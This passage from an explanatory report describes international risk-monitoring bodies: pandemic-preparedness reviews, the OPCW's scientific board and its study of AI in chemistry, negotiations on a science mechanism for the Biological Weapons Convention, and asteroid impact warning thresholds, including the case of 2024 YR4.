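The board accepted that existing measures of preparedness could not predict how a country would cope, and it asked for exercises that could. But it repeated its 2019 demand for a national coordinator almost word for word. It seems to have concluded that its advice had been right and that governments should have followed it. In GPMB's *State of the World's Preparedness* (2023), its co-chairs wrote that the 2019 prediction "could not have been more accurate". The board was right about the kind of pathogen and about how unready countries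 were, but COVID-19 killed far fewer people than its scenario assumed.

The Independent Panel reported in May 2021 that the pandemic had been preventable. It found weak links at every point, including an alarm system that was too slow. The WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days earlier than it did. The panel, like the board, wanted binding rules and regular outside scrutiny of countries. Governments took up some of these ideas:

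| Proposal | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger International Health Regulations | The board in 2020, the panel in 2021 | Governments adopted amendments in 2024, which took effect in September 2025 |
| An international pandemic framework | The board in 2020, the panel in 2021 | The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but it is not yet in force |
| A UN meeting of leaders | The board in 2020, the panel in 2021 | The UN held one in 2023 and one in 2026 |
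| Regular reviews of every country | The board in 2020, the panel in 2021 | The WHO launched a voluntary peer review, which countries have been slow to accept |
| A Global Health Threats Council of political leaders | The panel in 2021 | Governments have not created it |
| A wholly independent monitoring body | The panel, later the board | Governments have not created it |

The reforms that did happen are hard to credit to either body. The president of the European Council, Charles Michel, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020, two months after the board had asked for a framework and six months before the panel reported. The United States proposed its own amendments to the Regulations in 2022. The amended Regulations include a higher alert level for pandemics, whereas the board had wanted an intermediate one below a full emergency. They also require each country to name a national authority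 for the Regulations. This authority resembles the coordinator the board had twice asked for, although a government could meet the requirement by naming an office in the health ministry.

The panel has the stronger claim to have influenced the treaty. The World Health Assembly had asked for its review, so the Assembly had to discuss the report. Six months later, health ministers agreed at a special session to start negotiating the treaty. Governments had no similar obligation to discuss the board's warning, and the board was also at a disadvantage because it gave its main warning before the pandemic.

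The proposals that governments left out, a council of political leaders and an independent monitor, would have regularly told them that they were failing. In 2023 Devex's *UN pandemics declaration falls short of health leaders' expectations* reported that the draft for that year's UN meeting lacked both the council and a strong emphasis on monitoring. According to Medical Brief, critics said the final text committed governments to little beyond meeting again in 2026.

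### The board closes and the UN votes

The board, whose budget was always too small, ends its work this year. On 12 October it presented its final lessons in Berlin. *Getting Ahead of Pandemic Risk* covers why monitoring matters, what eight years of monitoring revealed and what a future monitor would need to hold politicians' attention (World Health Summit's *Launch of the GPMB Capstone Insights Report* (2026)).

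On the same day in New York, the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, after leaders had failed to adopt it by consensus on 25 September. Cullinan (2026), in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, reports that the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. The US delegate objected to passages on sexual and reproductive health, repeated references to equity, and mentions of the Regulations and the Pandemic Agreement. The United States had rejected the amended Regulations in 2025. The reported arguments had little to do with whether the world was ready for a pandemic.

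The declaration's 64 clauses acknowledge that the world is unprepared and that preparedness is underfunded by $15 billion a year. The July draft recognised the need for the WHO to streamline existing monitoring tools and data and to strengthen evidence-based monitoring. It included no replacement for the board, and it scheduled the Secretary-General's follow-up report for the Assembly's 2030–31 session.

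Friends of the High-Level Meeting's *As Ebola Deaths Rise, the UN Pandemic Declaration Must Deliver Measurable Commitments* (2026) asked governments to choose a successor urgently and to bring the follow-up report forward to within three years. The alliance includes the Independent Panel and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Negotiators revised the draft before the September meeting, according to Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting*, but after the vote the alliance still found few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments in the text.

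Giving the job to the WHO makes some sense, since it already collects the data and countries already report to it. But it would then be judging its own performance in the next emergency and that of the member states that fund it. Even the formally independent board was gentle with the WHO in 2019.

### Proposed successors

The board has asked for a permanent monitor, and in 2025 it proposed a Global Pandemic Risk Observatory to bring together risk analyses from different institutions (World Health Summit, *Launch of the 2025 GPMB Report*, 2025). Clark, Dzau and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Member States Have an Unmissable Responsibility to Better Protect Us* that a monitor should be independent of the organisations it judges, publish clear findings, fill gaps in what others track, have links to funding, and report to the World Health Assembly at the UN's request. They say it would need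 a well-resourced secretariat but not a large new institution.

Helen Clark co-chairs the Independent Panel and her co-author Joy Phumaphi co-chairs the board, so both have a stake in the idea. But their design addresses the board's main weaknesses, its lack of a mandate and its small budget.

A second proposal, made in 2025 by the biologist Colin Carlson and colleagues, is for a scientific body called the Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics. It would assess where pandemics are likely to come from and how the danger is changing, whereas the board mostly tracked readiness. The Independent Panel calls the lack of such an assessment a major gap and has suggested a yearly report on pandemic risks.

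Clark and colleagues give an example of what such work might achieve. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 involves the rare Bundibugyo species, and by July it was the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history. They argue that experts who had studied the forests where this species had appeared before might have recommended closer surveillance there. That is plausible, but it is easier to pick the right forest after an outbreak. A fair test would count how many other places the same experts would have recommended watching.

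There are several objections to a new body of either kind:

- It could add to the clutter. An official of an international organisation told The Independent Panel that in a new pandemic someone would simply create another scorecard.
- Countries may not want it. Some of the panel's interviewees said that governments listen more to their neighbours than to a global body whose relevance they question. The panel now favours a federated system in which regional bodies do much of the reviewing.
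- It might exaggerate. *Urgent pandemic messaging of WHO, World Bank, and G20* (2024) argues that inflated estimates of pandemic risk could draw money from diseases that do more harm. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year, roughly twice the expected yearly toll of a severe influenza pandemic at a 1% annual chance.
- Governments could withhold evidence. In 2025 the WHO's own expert group could not settle the origin of COVID-19, partly because China had not shared data it had requested. If governments also had to approve a panel's summary line by line, as they do at the IPCC, any sentence about laboratory accidents could take days.

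The objection about exaggeration has some force against the board, which never published a probability that anyone could check, but less against a scientific panel, whose job would include producing one. An average also does not distinguish a steady toll from a sudden one, which can overwhelm hospitals and close schools around the world at once.

Governments already knew in 2019 that they lacked plans, money and masks, so ignorance wasn't what held them back. This is a harder problem for the scientific panel, because better science would not by itself persuade a finance ministry to fund preparations. It could still help direct scarce money to the right places, and perhaps stop a country from preparing only for influenza.

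In a survey for The Independent Panel's *The current state of Pandemic Prevention Preparedness and Response monitoring* (2026), most respondents favoured a mechanism to monitor pandemic risk. The principles they shared included both accountability and a non-punitive approach. These can conflict, because governments will more readily report their weaknesses if they expect help instead of blame. A link to funding may therefore be the most useful feature in Clark and colleagues' design, though it could also tempt countries to exaggerate their weaknesses.

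The Pandemic Agreement could eventually provide its own monitor. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and governments are still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. Its mechanism for supporting implementation would come only at the second conference of its members, which the Independent Panel expects six years after the agreement takes effect. In the meantime, the panel wants a transitional body that, unlike the board in 2019, has the right to report to the World Health Assembly, the UN General Assembly and the World Bank's governing bodies.

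## Who advises governments on the science of chemical and biological weapons?

The treaty against chemical weapons requires a standing board to give governments scientific advice. Governments have no such board for biological weapons, which could kill far more people. They have been negotiating over one since 2023, and the talks are in their last scheduled week.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to set up a Scientific Advisory Board (Article VIII). The Director-General can also create temporary working groups on particular questions. The board reports to the Director-General, so governments receive its advice with his comments attached.

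### A few days a year, and working groups in between

The Director-General chooses the board's 25 members from governments' nominees, and four new members had joined by the April 2025 session (OPCW, 2025). Sessions last four or five days. The OPCW's list of the board's documents shows three sessions each in 2021 and 2022, and one a year from 2023 to 2025.

The Director-General usually replies to the board's reports within weeks. The board finished its 2024 session report on 31 May, and the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) followed on 4 July.

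The board meets for only a few days a year, so temporary working groups do most of the detailed work. They can include outside experts, and they close when they have reported. Since 2014 such groups have reported on education, verification, investigative science, toxins from living things, AI, and the overlap between chemistry and biology. Another, on chemical forensics, finished its work at the end of 2025. The OPCW's regular budget doesn't cover everything the board does, and OPCW staff have repeatedly asked states to donate to a trust fund. The European Union and the United States paid for the AI group's activities, and China hosted one of its meetings.

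The treaty's members hold a conference every five years to review the treaty, and the board writes a long report on scientific developments for each one. According to the OPCW (2024), the board wrote the latest report in February 2023 and in 2024 began discussing its approach to the next conference. But the 2018 and 2023 conferences both ended without an agreed final document, mainly because of disputes between Russia and Western states, many of them over Syria. So no conference has formally endorsed the board's recommendations since 2013. The Director-General could still act on recommendations within his own powers, as he did on AI.

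### Salisbury and the lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people. It also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and inspectors check. Using an unlisted poison as a weapon is just as illegal, but states don't have to report making it, so inspectors have little reason to look for it.

For years the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals omitted Novichoks, a family of Soviet nerve agents, although a chemist from the Soviet programme had written about them publicly. In its report for the 2013 review conference, the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. The board depends on published research and on what governments choose to share, and governments that knew more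 had reasons to keep quiet, including a wish not to spread the knowledge.

In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman who came into contact with the poison died in July. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. On 2 May the OPCW's Director-General asked all member states for information on new types of nerve agents. He also consulted the board, which appears to have advised him that summer. The OPCW's public list of documents includes his request to states but no reply from the board, so outsiders can't judge how closely governments followed its advice.

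States then had to agree on what to add. Any member can propose a change to the schedules. The Director-General evaluates the proposal, and the Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, makes a recommendation. If no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. Otherwise, the full conference of member states decides.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed additions to the treaty's list of chemicals in October 2018, and the Council backed the proposal in January 2019. Russia objected and proposed its own list, which included chemicals it associated with Western research. After Russia revised its list, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The four new entries took effect in June 2020 and were the first additions since the treaty came into force.

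The board and the OPCW's staff could say whether a chemical met the treaty's criteria for listing, but they could not make Russia accept controls on weapons it denied having made. Russia probably accepted the controls because the other side accepted its list too. The two sides agreed 20 months after the attack, which is fast for a treaty with 193 members.

The board's earlier silence is harder to assess. If it had pressed the matter in 2013, states might have listed the agents before the Salisbury attack. Listing would probably not have stopped the attack, because a government willing to poison someone abroad would also be willing to leave a chemical off its declaration. But it would have made stocks of the agents easier to challenge and given laboratories an earlier reason to prepare to identify them.

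### Chemicals that act on the central nervous system

The treaty allows some toxic chemicals, such as tear gas, for law enforcement. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by filling it with an aerosol that made people unconscious. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the chemical. Governments disagreed for years over whether the law-enforcement exception covered such substances, which act on the central nervous system instead of irritating the eyes and skin.

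The board answered that nobody can control how much of an aerosol each person in a building breathes in, so a dose that subdues one person may kill another. It came to regard the technical discussion as exhausted and the remaining choice as one for policymakers, but it continued to raise the subject with governments, for example in a presentation to delegates at the 2017 conference of member states.

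Australia, Switzerland, the United States and others gathered support for a decision that the conference adopted in December 2021, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions. It declared that the aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with the exception for law enforcement. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against. Opponents argued that the decision in effect amended the treaty without following the formal procedure.

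The decision came 19 years after the siege, when its sponsors stopped waiting for consensus, which the OPCW usually seeks, and set out to win a vote instead. A lack of new science had not been the obstacle. The result was weaker than the one on Novichoks, because a government that voted no can say that it never shared the majority's reading of the treaty. The conference also asked the board to keep these chemicals under scientific review, so a later conference can return to the question with new evidence.

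Member states act faster on advice that doesn't threaten anyone's interests. For example, a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported on education and ethics for chemists in November 2014, and about a year later the member states created a separate advisory board on education and outreach.

### The study of artificial intelligence

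The board first pointed to the growth of chemical databases in a 2012 report that said little about AI itself. It discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017, covered it in part of a chapter in 2018 and held another workshop on it in 2022. In 2023 it recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI in chemistry for risks and opportunities. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, called a meeting of AI experts in April 2024 and announced a working group that July. In October, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat, which drew 190 people from 46 member states.

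The group began its one-year term on 1 January 2025. It had 15 members from 14 countries, and Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a member of the board, chaired it. Arias asked the group what new things AI lets chemists do, what risks and opportunities this creates for the treaty, and how the OPCW could use AI. The questions covered six areas, including synthesis planning, automated laboratories and inspector training.

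The group relied mostly on expert testimony. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its final report, lists 26 presentations, including 13 by invited experts, 10 by the group's own members and three by OPCW staff. The members thank the outside speakers for providing the main basis for the recommendations. The group met three times in person, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year. Expert testimony can show which tools exist and how chemists use them, but it is weaker evidence of how much these tools would help someone with bad intentions. Researchers would have to measure that with controlled tests.

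The group concluded that AI is already changing parts of chemistry that matter to the treaty, and that people could misuse the same tools to reduce the time and expertise needed to make a weapon. It paid particular attention to automated laboratories that chemists can run remotely, which are still most common in advanced research but are becoming easier to buy. As they spread, the signs that inspectors traditionally look for may change, because a weapons programme might need fewer skilled people on site.

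It made 16 recommendations in five areas:

| Area | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Track AI and automated laboratories through regular assessments and meetings with developers |
| Outreach | 4 | Make software companies aware of the treaty; help national authorities recognise misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process states' declarations and find inconsistencies in them, with staff checking the results |
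| Readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists; train inspectors in simulated facilities; look for threats that the schedules miss |
| Capacity building | 2 | Pair countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that are developing them |

Eight of the 16 recommendations are about tools, staff and training that would help the OPCW do its existing job better. The Director-General can start on many of these if he has the money. The outreach recommendations are harder to carry out because the treaty binds only states. The OPCW can explain the risks to a software company, but only a national government can require the company to check its customers.

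In a slide presentation, Peter Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, described the group's work as "policy-neutral" (*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*). The group left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. This probably makes it easier for experts from China, the United States and Europe to sign the same text, but it also means that the report doesn't say which companies or governments should do more.

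In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Arias told the council on 10 March that the report was online and that he hoped governments would find it useful, but that the board still had to adopt it formally before he could endorse it. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) welcomed the board's recommendations on emerging technologies. The OPCW does not appear to have published a formal response since. Arias's second and final term ended in July, so the decisions on hiring and spending may fall to his successor.

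The delay matters more for AI than for most of the board's subjects. The group concluded that AI is changing too quickly for any single, time-limited assessment to be sufficient, and it proposed periodic reviews by staff, expert meetings or smaller groups of the board. The OPCW has not yet organised any of these, so its most detailed study of AI still rests on evidence the group heard in 2025.

### Looking for gaps in the treaty

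The board assesses how new science affects the treaty. A new chemical might fall outside the treaty's schedules, a new production method might be harder for inspectors to recognise, or a new instrument might help them. The board does not estimate how many people the worst chemical attack could kill, or how likely such an attack is.

For chemical weapons this is a reasonable choice. A poison does not spread from person to person as an infection does, so the harm is limited by how much an attacker can make and release. Armies used more than 100,000 tonnes of chemical agents in the First World War and killed roughly 90,000 people with them. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of the world's population, is almost 9,000 times that number. A board that spent its few days a year on catastrophes of that size would have less time for the smaller attacks that do happen, such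 as those in Syria.

But without estimates of harm or likelihood, the board has trouble ranking its concerns. The AI group recommends both a secure chatbot, for tasks such as drafting emails and translating documents, and a search for chemical threats that nobody has yet listed, but its report gives no order of priority. A Director-General with a limited budget might understandably begin with the chatbot, which is cheaper and easier to deliver.

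The AI group also limited its scope from the start to developments directly relevant to the OPCW's mandate, leaving out "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". This kept a one-year project manageable, and governments are more likely to act on a tool that already exists. But extreme outcomes usually look speculative until shortly before they become possible, so if the experts closest to a hazard leave them out, someone else has to examine them.

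Living things produce toxins, and both the Chemical and the Biological Weapons Conventions cover them. In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with a toxin first found in frogs. Arias replied that the chemical treaty treats a toxin the same whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory, and that states could also raise the matter under the biological one. The board can draw on a working group's 2023 report on toxins. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent group of experts.

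### The biological treaty has no scientists of its own

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW, which employs several hundred people. An Implementation Support Unit at the UN in Geneva organises its meetings. The unit began with three staff, and in 2022 the treaty's members agreed to add a fourth post.

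The biological treaty therefore has fewer resources than the chemical treaty, although it covers the greater danger. A pathogen can multiply and travel, so a small release could in principle become a pandemic, and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned in 2019 that an engineered pandemic might be worse than any natural one. The history of the treaties explains the mismatch. Governments negotiated the biological treaty during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union resisted inspections. The Soviet Union later ran a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of the treaty. Governments finished the chemical treaty in 1992, after the Cold War, and gave it an inspectorate. In the 1990s they tried to add legally binding checks to the biological treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

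Richard Guthrie, who has followed the treaty's meetings for many years, defends its record despite these weaknesses. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a series of daily reports, he notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. He may be right, but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the practical difficulties of using such weapons. Those difficulties could shrink as biology advances, and governments would want to know if they did.

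Governments currently receive scientific information about biological weapons from several separate sources. The support unit has written background papers before review conferences, and states bring papers and experts of their own. The members also held expert meetings on science and technology in 2018, 2019 and 2021. No group has the task of weighing all this material and telling governments which changes matter, which is what the OPCW's board does for chemistry.

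### Designs for a scientific body, and a trial in Trieste

Most proposals follow one of three models. The first is a small board of selected experts like the OPCW's. Russia suggested a scientific advisory committee in 2016, and other states have put forward versions of the idea. A small board can work quickly, but states without a member on it may distrust what it writes. The second is an open forum to which every state can send scientists, but a meeting of more than a hundred delegations is likely to produce a list of opinions. The third combines them, with an open group to discuss the science and a small committee to write it up.

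In 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, held a trial of a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention in Trieste, Italy. Scientists from different parts of the world acted as the body, working through a scientific topic and producing advice as they would for the treaty's members. The trial made the proposal more concrete for diplomats, many of whom had never worked with a scientific committee. The OPCW's board has shown for over two decades that experts can cooperate on such a subject. The trial tested this too, but it could not test whether governments would nominate independent people or accept an unwelcome finding.

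The negotiators have settled on the combined model. Their draft provides for a Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 members, the same size as the OPCW's board. Temporary working groups would study particular topics. The table compares the draft with the existing board.

| | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Draft science mechanism for the BWC |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention | A decision by the treaty's review conference in 2027 |
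| Choice of experts | The Director-General appoints them from governments' nominees | The mechanism's chair would compile a list from governments' nominees, and the review conference would adopt it as a package |
| Who receives the advice | The Director-General, who replies and passes it to states | All member states every year, with a compilation for each five-yearly review conference |
| Support | Staff of the OPCW | No comparable organisation |
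| Status | 39 sessions by April 2025 | Negotiators have not agreed on the full text |

The draft would give governments a more direct role than they have at the OPCW in choosing the experts and receiving their reports. This was partly unavoidable, because the BWC has no director-general who could do these jobs.

### Why states disagree

All sides accept that the experts should act as individuals, but they interpret this differently. In February 2026 negotiators discussed how to replace a committee member who had to leave. Either the expert's government or the mechanism's chair would name the replacement. Many delegations prefer the chair, because letting a government refill a seat suggests that the seat belongs to that government (CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026)).

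In August, negotiators returned to the issue of experts' independence. They asked what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest, and whether the nominating government would share the blame, but left the question open. Guthrie, who has sat on such committees, thinks the risk to an expert's reputation is already a strong deterrent. That argument is more convincing for scientists whose careers depend on international trust than for those whose careers depend mainly on a ministry at home.

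Delegations also disagree about what the reports should contain, with some wanting conclusions and recommendations and others preferring a short summary of the discussion, including the opposing views. A summary is safer for governments that fear being accused, but gives the rest little to act on. Guthrie thinks it is a mistake to fix the form of the reports too early, because good advice depends on a conversation in which scientists can tell officials that they have asked the wrong question.

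States also disagreed on whether reports should come every year or only for the review conference. In August they compromised on annual reports with a five-year compilation. The United States alone opposed wording on equitable geographical representation among the experts, which many developing countries consider essential.

Most of the difficulty lies outside science. The working group has to agree by consensus on a whole package, and developing countries have long wanted more help with peaceful biology in return for stricter rules. The draft therefore pairs the science mechanism with a second one for international cooperation, and negotiators have even rearranged paragraphs so that the two texts match. Three disputes in that package are hard to resolve:

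- Countries that import biological materials and equipment want to challenge refusals to sell to them. Exporters want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme.
- The United States objected to letting donors that are not member states, such as the EU, pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands said that it would probably not contribute if the EU could not.
- Some states want future talks on verification to cover legally binding measures, and the United States has questioned that wording.

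Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions, according to Guthrie. Their ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including this one. But he also reports that the United States has objected on several subjects, so the split is not simply between the West and its rivals.

The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, set aside two of the most divisive issues so that other work could continue. One is whether the new bodies would have to decide by consensus. A consensus rule could matter more than any other clause on science, because if a single objection could block a finding, the committee would struggle to report on a danger that some government preferred to ignore. The OPCW's board avoids part of this problem, since no government has to approve its text.

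### The last five days

The working group was supposed to finish in December 2025, but it ran out of time and added a session in February 2026. Guthrie (2025) noted that the days for it would come from the meetings planned for August or December, and they came from August's. At the group's ninth session, in August 2025, delegations refused to confirm in public several paragraphs that they had accepted in private. Meyer sent them home early on the first day and told them to consider whether they wanted to be serious.

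Small groups then made progress, especially on science. By the end of the week they had settled the reporting schedule, the temporary working groups and several paragraphs on the committee's membership. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology team, also identifies the science mechanism as an area of measurable progress, and transfer controls as deeply contested. Staffing was one obstacle, because several small groups met at the same time and some delegations had only one person in Geneva.

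The support unit calculated that delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally. The talks are further from success than this figure suggests, because the remaining 6.5% contains most of the political disputes, and even the formally agreed paragraphs bind nobody unless the whole text passes. A country that objects to one sentence about sanctions could therefore block the creation of a scientific committee that it has fully accepted.

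The working group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the review conference follows in 2027. Meyer has warned that the group may need to find ways for that conference to put its decisions into effect immediately. If the conference only started another process, the new bodies might have to wait for the next review conference in 2032, a decade after governments set up the working group. Meyer opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not found in nature, and said that governments' understanding could fall behind.

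Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, told delegates that he was optimistic but that the process could implode without an agreement. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. He has heard individual delegates wonder about using another forum, and he thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no clause on peaceful cooperation, so scientific advice would no longer depend on a bargain over trade and aid. But it does not prohibit developing or possessing the weapons, and a scientific body under it might have a weak mandate to study research that could lead to such weapons.

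## How are small chances of an asteroid impact handled?

Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth on a particular day, and they agreed years in advance what to do if that chance passes 1%. They work through two networks that grew out of UN recommendations in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks asteroids and warns governments, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) advises on deflecting them.

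### Two voluntary networks

The UN working group that proposed the networks wanted countries with little astronomy to hear about threats too. IAWN is not based on a treaty and operates independently of the UN, according to SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*. Observatories, institutes and individuals join by signing a statement of intent. IAWN had eight signatories in early 2017, including a British amateur astronomer, according to IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017). By September 2024 it had 60 signatories from 28 countries, according to NASA (2024), which coordinates the network.

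SMPAG consists of space agencies and government offices that could contribute to a mission. It had 20 members in October 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth asteroids overview*. The European Space Agency (ESA) chairs it, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs is its secretariat. *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists the Chinese, American and Pakistani agencies as attending.

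Both networks report every year, as observers, to a scientific subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, whose recommendations go on to the General Assembly. No state has to respond to a warning from IAWN.

Much of the work depends on NASA and ESA, and Rhodes and Kemp worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. Wildfires near Los Angeles tested this dependence on a small scale in January 2025, when they shut down the servers of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for the first time in decades. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025), describes how one analyst, Davide Farnocchia, kept calculating orbits from his home in Idaho while two European centres ran their own calculations. The work continued, but few people in the world can do these calculations.

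### Three triggers

The networks agreed on three triggers, and an asteroid must meet every condition in a row of the table:

| What should happen | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns governments | More than 1% | More than 10 metres | Any |
| Countries begin preparing on the ground | More than 10% | More than 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | More than 1% | More than 50 metres | Within 50 years |

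IAWN and SMPAG chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people and warning them too late. They set the 10-metre limit because most objects above that size can send a blast or fragments to the ground. The 20-metre limit reflects the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. That meteor, about 18 metres across, damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people. The long horizon for space missions leaves time to send a spacecraft to study the asteroid first.

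If the calculations are sound, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 1% chance of impact will miss. The networks accept this because a warning costs little and they can withdraw it within weeks. Preparing on the ground costs much more, which helps explain why the threshold for it is 10%. Neither network is responsible for those preparations, so each government has to decide whether to begin them.

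### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use the Torino scale to explain possible impacts to the public. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do. Level 1 is a routine discovery. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction, and the public and officials should pay attention if the possible collision is less than a decade away. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen. Level 10 is for those that would cause a global climatic catastrophe. Such collisions happen once in 100,000 years or less often, according to *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*.

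The scale is less useful to specialists, as Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, pointed out. An asteroid gets the same score whether it might arrive in 90 days or 90 years, and two nearly identical cases can fall on either side of a boundary. They proposed the Palermo scale, which compares a possible impact with the ordinary risk from all asteroids and comets over the same period:

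PS = log10(PI / (fB × DT))

fB = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

- PS is the value on the Palermo scale.
- PI is the probability of the impact.
- DT is the number of years until it might happen.
- fB is the background frequency, the number of impacts per year that release at least as much energy.
- E is the energy of the impact in megatons of TNT.

On the Palermo scale, a value of 0 means that the asteroid is as likely to hit as a random object of at least the same energy is to hit before the date of the possible impact. Each step of 1 is a factor of ten, so −2 means 1% as likely and +2 means 100 times as likely. According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, values between −2 and 0 call for careful monitoring, and positive values for some concern.

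The Palermo scale shows a weakness in IAWN's trigger. If astronomers found an asteroid one kilometre across with a 0.5% chance of hitting the Earth in 20 years, its Palermo value would be about +1.7, based on an impact energy of about 47,000 megatons at a typical speed and density. The highest value on record is +1.07, for the asteroid Apophis in 2004, according to a list in ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025). Yet the trigger would not require a warning for the kilometre-wide asteroid, because 0.5% is below the 1% threshold, but would require one for an 11-metre rock with a 1.1% chance of impact. Astronomers would speak up anyway, since their data are public. But a panel that copied the rule for other hazards should lower the threshold as the possible harm grows.

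### 2024 YR4: from discovery to 3%

On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had passed the Earth two days earlier at about twice the distance of the Moon. It had approached from the daytime side of the sky, where telescopes could not detect it. If it had hit the Earth on that pass, there would probably have been no warning.

Three centres calculate impact probabilities independently: one at JPL, ESA's centre in Italy, and NEODyS, an Italian service. All three found a roughly 0.05% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032, and raised it to level 1 on the Torino scale. Two or three objects a year reach that level, usually for only days.

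Radar could have measured the orbit of 2024 YR4 precisely, but the last chance to use the Goldstone radar in California was on 29 December, before NASA had confirmed the level 1 rating. The more powerful Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have observed the asteroid later, but the telescope collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at JPL, thinks Arecibo's observations would probably have removed 2024 YR4 from the risk list early.

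Instead, the probability climbed for seven weeks, although the asteroid was not becoming more dangerous. Astronomers did not know its exact path, so they calculated a long, thin region where it might be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth occupied a tiny part of that region. As new observations shrank the region, the Earth took up a larger share of it, until the region no longer included the Earth.

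A simple formula reproduces the official numbers quite closely. Gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss, so for this one the Earth was in effect a target about 16,800 km wide. If d is the distance between the Earth and the asteroid's most likely position, and s is the standard deviation of that position, both in kilometres, then:

chance of impact ≈ 16,800 / (2.5 × s) × e^(−d² / 2s²)

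| Date in 2025 | d | s | Formula | JPL's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 7,000 km | 535,000 km | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 123,000 km | 153,000 km | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 217,000 km | 119,000 km | 1.1% | 1.1% |

On 27 January the most likely path almost grazed the Earth, but the uncertainty was so large that the chance of a hit was only about 1%. By 18 February the most likely path was much farther away, but the uncertainty had shrunk so much that the chance of a hit had more than doubled.

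### The notices

On 21 January the three centres estimated the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%. According to Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, their analysts compared data and methods and agreed that small differences did not matter, but that all three estimates should cross 1% together. They did so on 27 January. Even with a fixed threshold, analysts have room to judge which observations to trust when an estimate is close to it.

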